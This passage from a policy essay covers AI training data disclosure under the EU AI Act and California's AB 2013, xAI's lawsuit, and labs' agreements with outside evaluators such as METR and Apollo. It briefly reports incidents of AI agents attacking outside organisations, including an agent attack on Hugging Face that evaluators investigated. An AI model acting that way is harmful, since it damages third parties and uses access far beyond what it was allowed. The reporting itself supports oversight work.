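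Enforcement seems to have had some effect. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no training data summaries, seven months after the requirement took effect. All three have since published them. The researchers had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and have now found 80, though part of the increase comes from new models and longer searching.

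The published summaries haven't given full answers. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab now lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it can't find one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. IBM's Granite 4.1 is also on the list, although IBM led the 2025 transparency index. The list is preliminary, and the researchers say that summaries are hard to find, so some of the missing ones may exist.

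Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary and had not joined informal talks. The office also sent separate requests about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. In Mondaq's account, neither set of requests concerns a model's size or compute, so the office may not yet have used its right to the facts that labs guard most closely. It can fine a company that fails to provide a proper summary up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

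### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. The company argues that the law forces it to speak about how it builds its Grok models, in breach of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague. It also argues that its datasets are trade secrets, and that making it publish facts about them would amount to taking its property without compensation. Rivals, it says, could learn what data to collect even from a partial account of its sources.

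On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces his reasoning on free speech. He found that the law gives customers information they can use to choose between products, so it probably regulates commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily than other speech. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he found that xAI had described the AI industry in general and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data.

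xAI appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. They seemed sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could lose it and still win the case.

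Forrest's question points to a difficulty for California. The state defends AB 2013 partly on the ground that it requires only high-level descriptions, and xAI's own published summary, which names broad groups of data, suggests that complying is little burden. If the state started to require the names of websites and datasets, the summaries would become useful to authors but also more useful to competitors, which would make xAI's trade-secret argument much stronger.

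### Evaluators inside the labs

The labs can also let outsiders examine their models and methods privately. In the past, such evaluators had little control over what they published. In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had checked whether criminals could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous by training it further. METR (2025) disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about the review.

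In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators to work inside the labs and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, including access like an employee's, and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Evaluators also wrote an open letter asking for, at minimum, control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

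The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Reuters reported in October that, as recently as the 5th, both had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

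Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. Its first embedded evaluator is to be Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, it could block Faculty's first report, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't seek to approve whole reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

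A lab can influence a report without a formal veto. METR and Redwood Research spent six days over three visits investigating the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and received a fuller set of records only on the last visit. They told Reuters that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments but, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, had kept everything important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected what they wrote.

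### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes many of the agreements' terms. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can see source code, training data and copies of models saved during training, all of which OpenAI withholds from the public.

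Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms leave Apollo much freer to publish than METR was in 2025, though readers may still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

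Access falls well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages or freely choose whom to talk to. Transluce's first study lasts only six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one large training run, less than it had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but former OpenAI safety researchers made similar criticisms.

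OpenAI had dismissed three of those researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, and evaluators' written rights to publish are less useful if employees won't talk to them.

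### Confidential or public disclosure

The best argument for disclosing technical details only to officials is that it largely removes the labs' main reason for secrecy, since an official who knows Astra's parameter count can't use it to undercut OpenAI's prices. The AI Office could also compare several labs' exact compute figures, whereas outsiders' estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Legal powers matter because voluntary access is uneven. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, in May 2026, before enforcement began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer.

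Officials may not ask the right questions, and the public can't easily tell whether they did. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the AI Office questioned both labs about their agents' attacks on outside organisations after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. The labs' answers need not become public. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and that officials who see only the results may not notice that these were choices. She proposes a public list of such choices, with each developer required to state what it chose.

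When disclosure is public, people whom no official would have thought to consult can find mistakes. Epoch AI measured the dots on DeepMind's scaling chart, which an official with the chart in a confidential file would have had little reason to do. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares AB 2013 to a law on ingredient labels and gives the example of child abuse images in a widely used dataset, which outside researchers discovered because they could look inside it. But neither OpenAI's California summary nor its EU one would allow such a discovery, and a company that fears lawsuits has good reason to keep its summaries vague.

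Whether disclosure should be public or confidential therefore depends on the item. Lists of websites need to be public, because authors and publishers are the people most likely to recognise their own sites and care that they are listed. Officials can use parameter counts and compute figures immediately, but rivals benefit from them mainly while a model is new. The law could require labs to disclose these figures confidentially at release and publish them a few years later, much as Google describes its chips after using them for a while. None of the laws in the first table sets such a delay. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has replaced it several times since, so publishing its size now would probably do the company very little harm.
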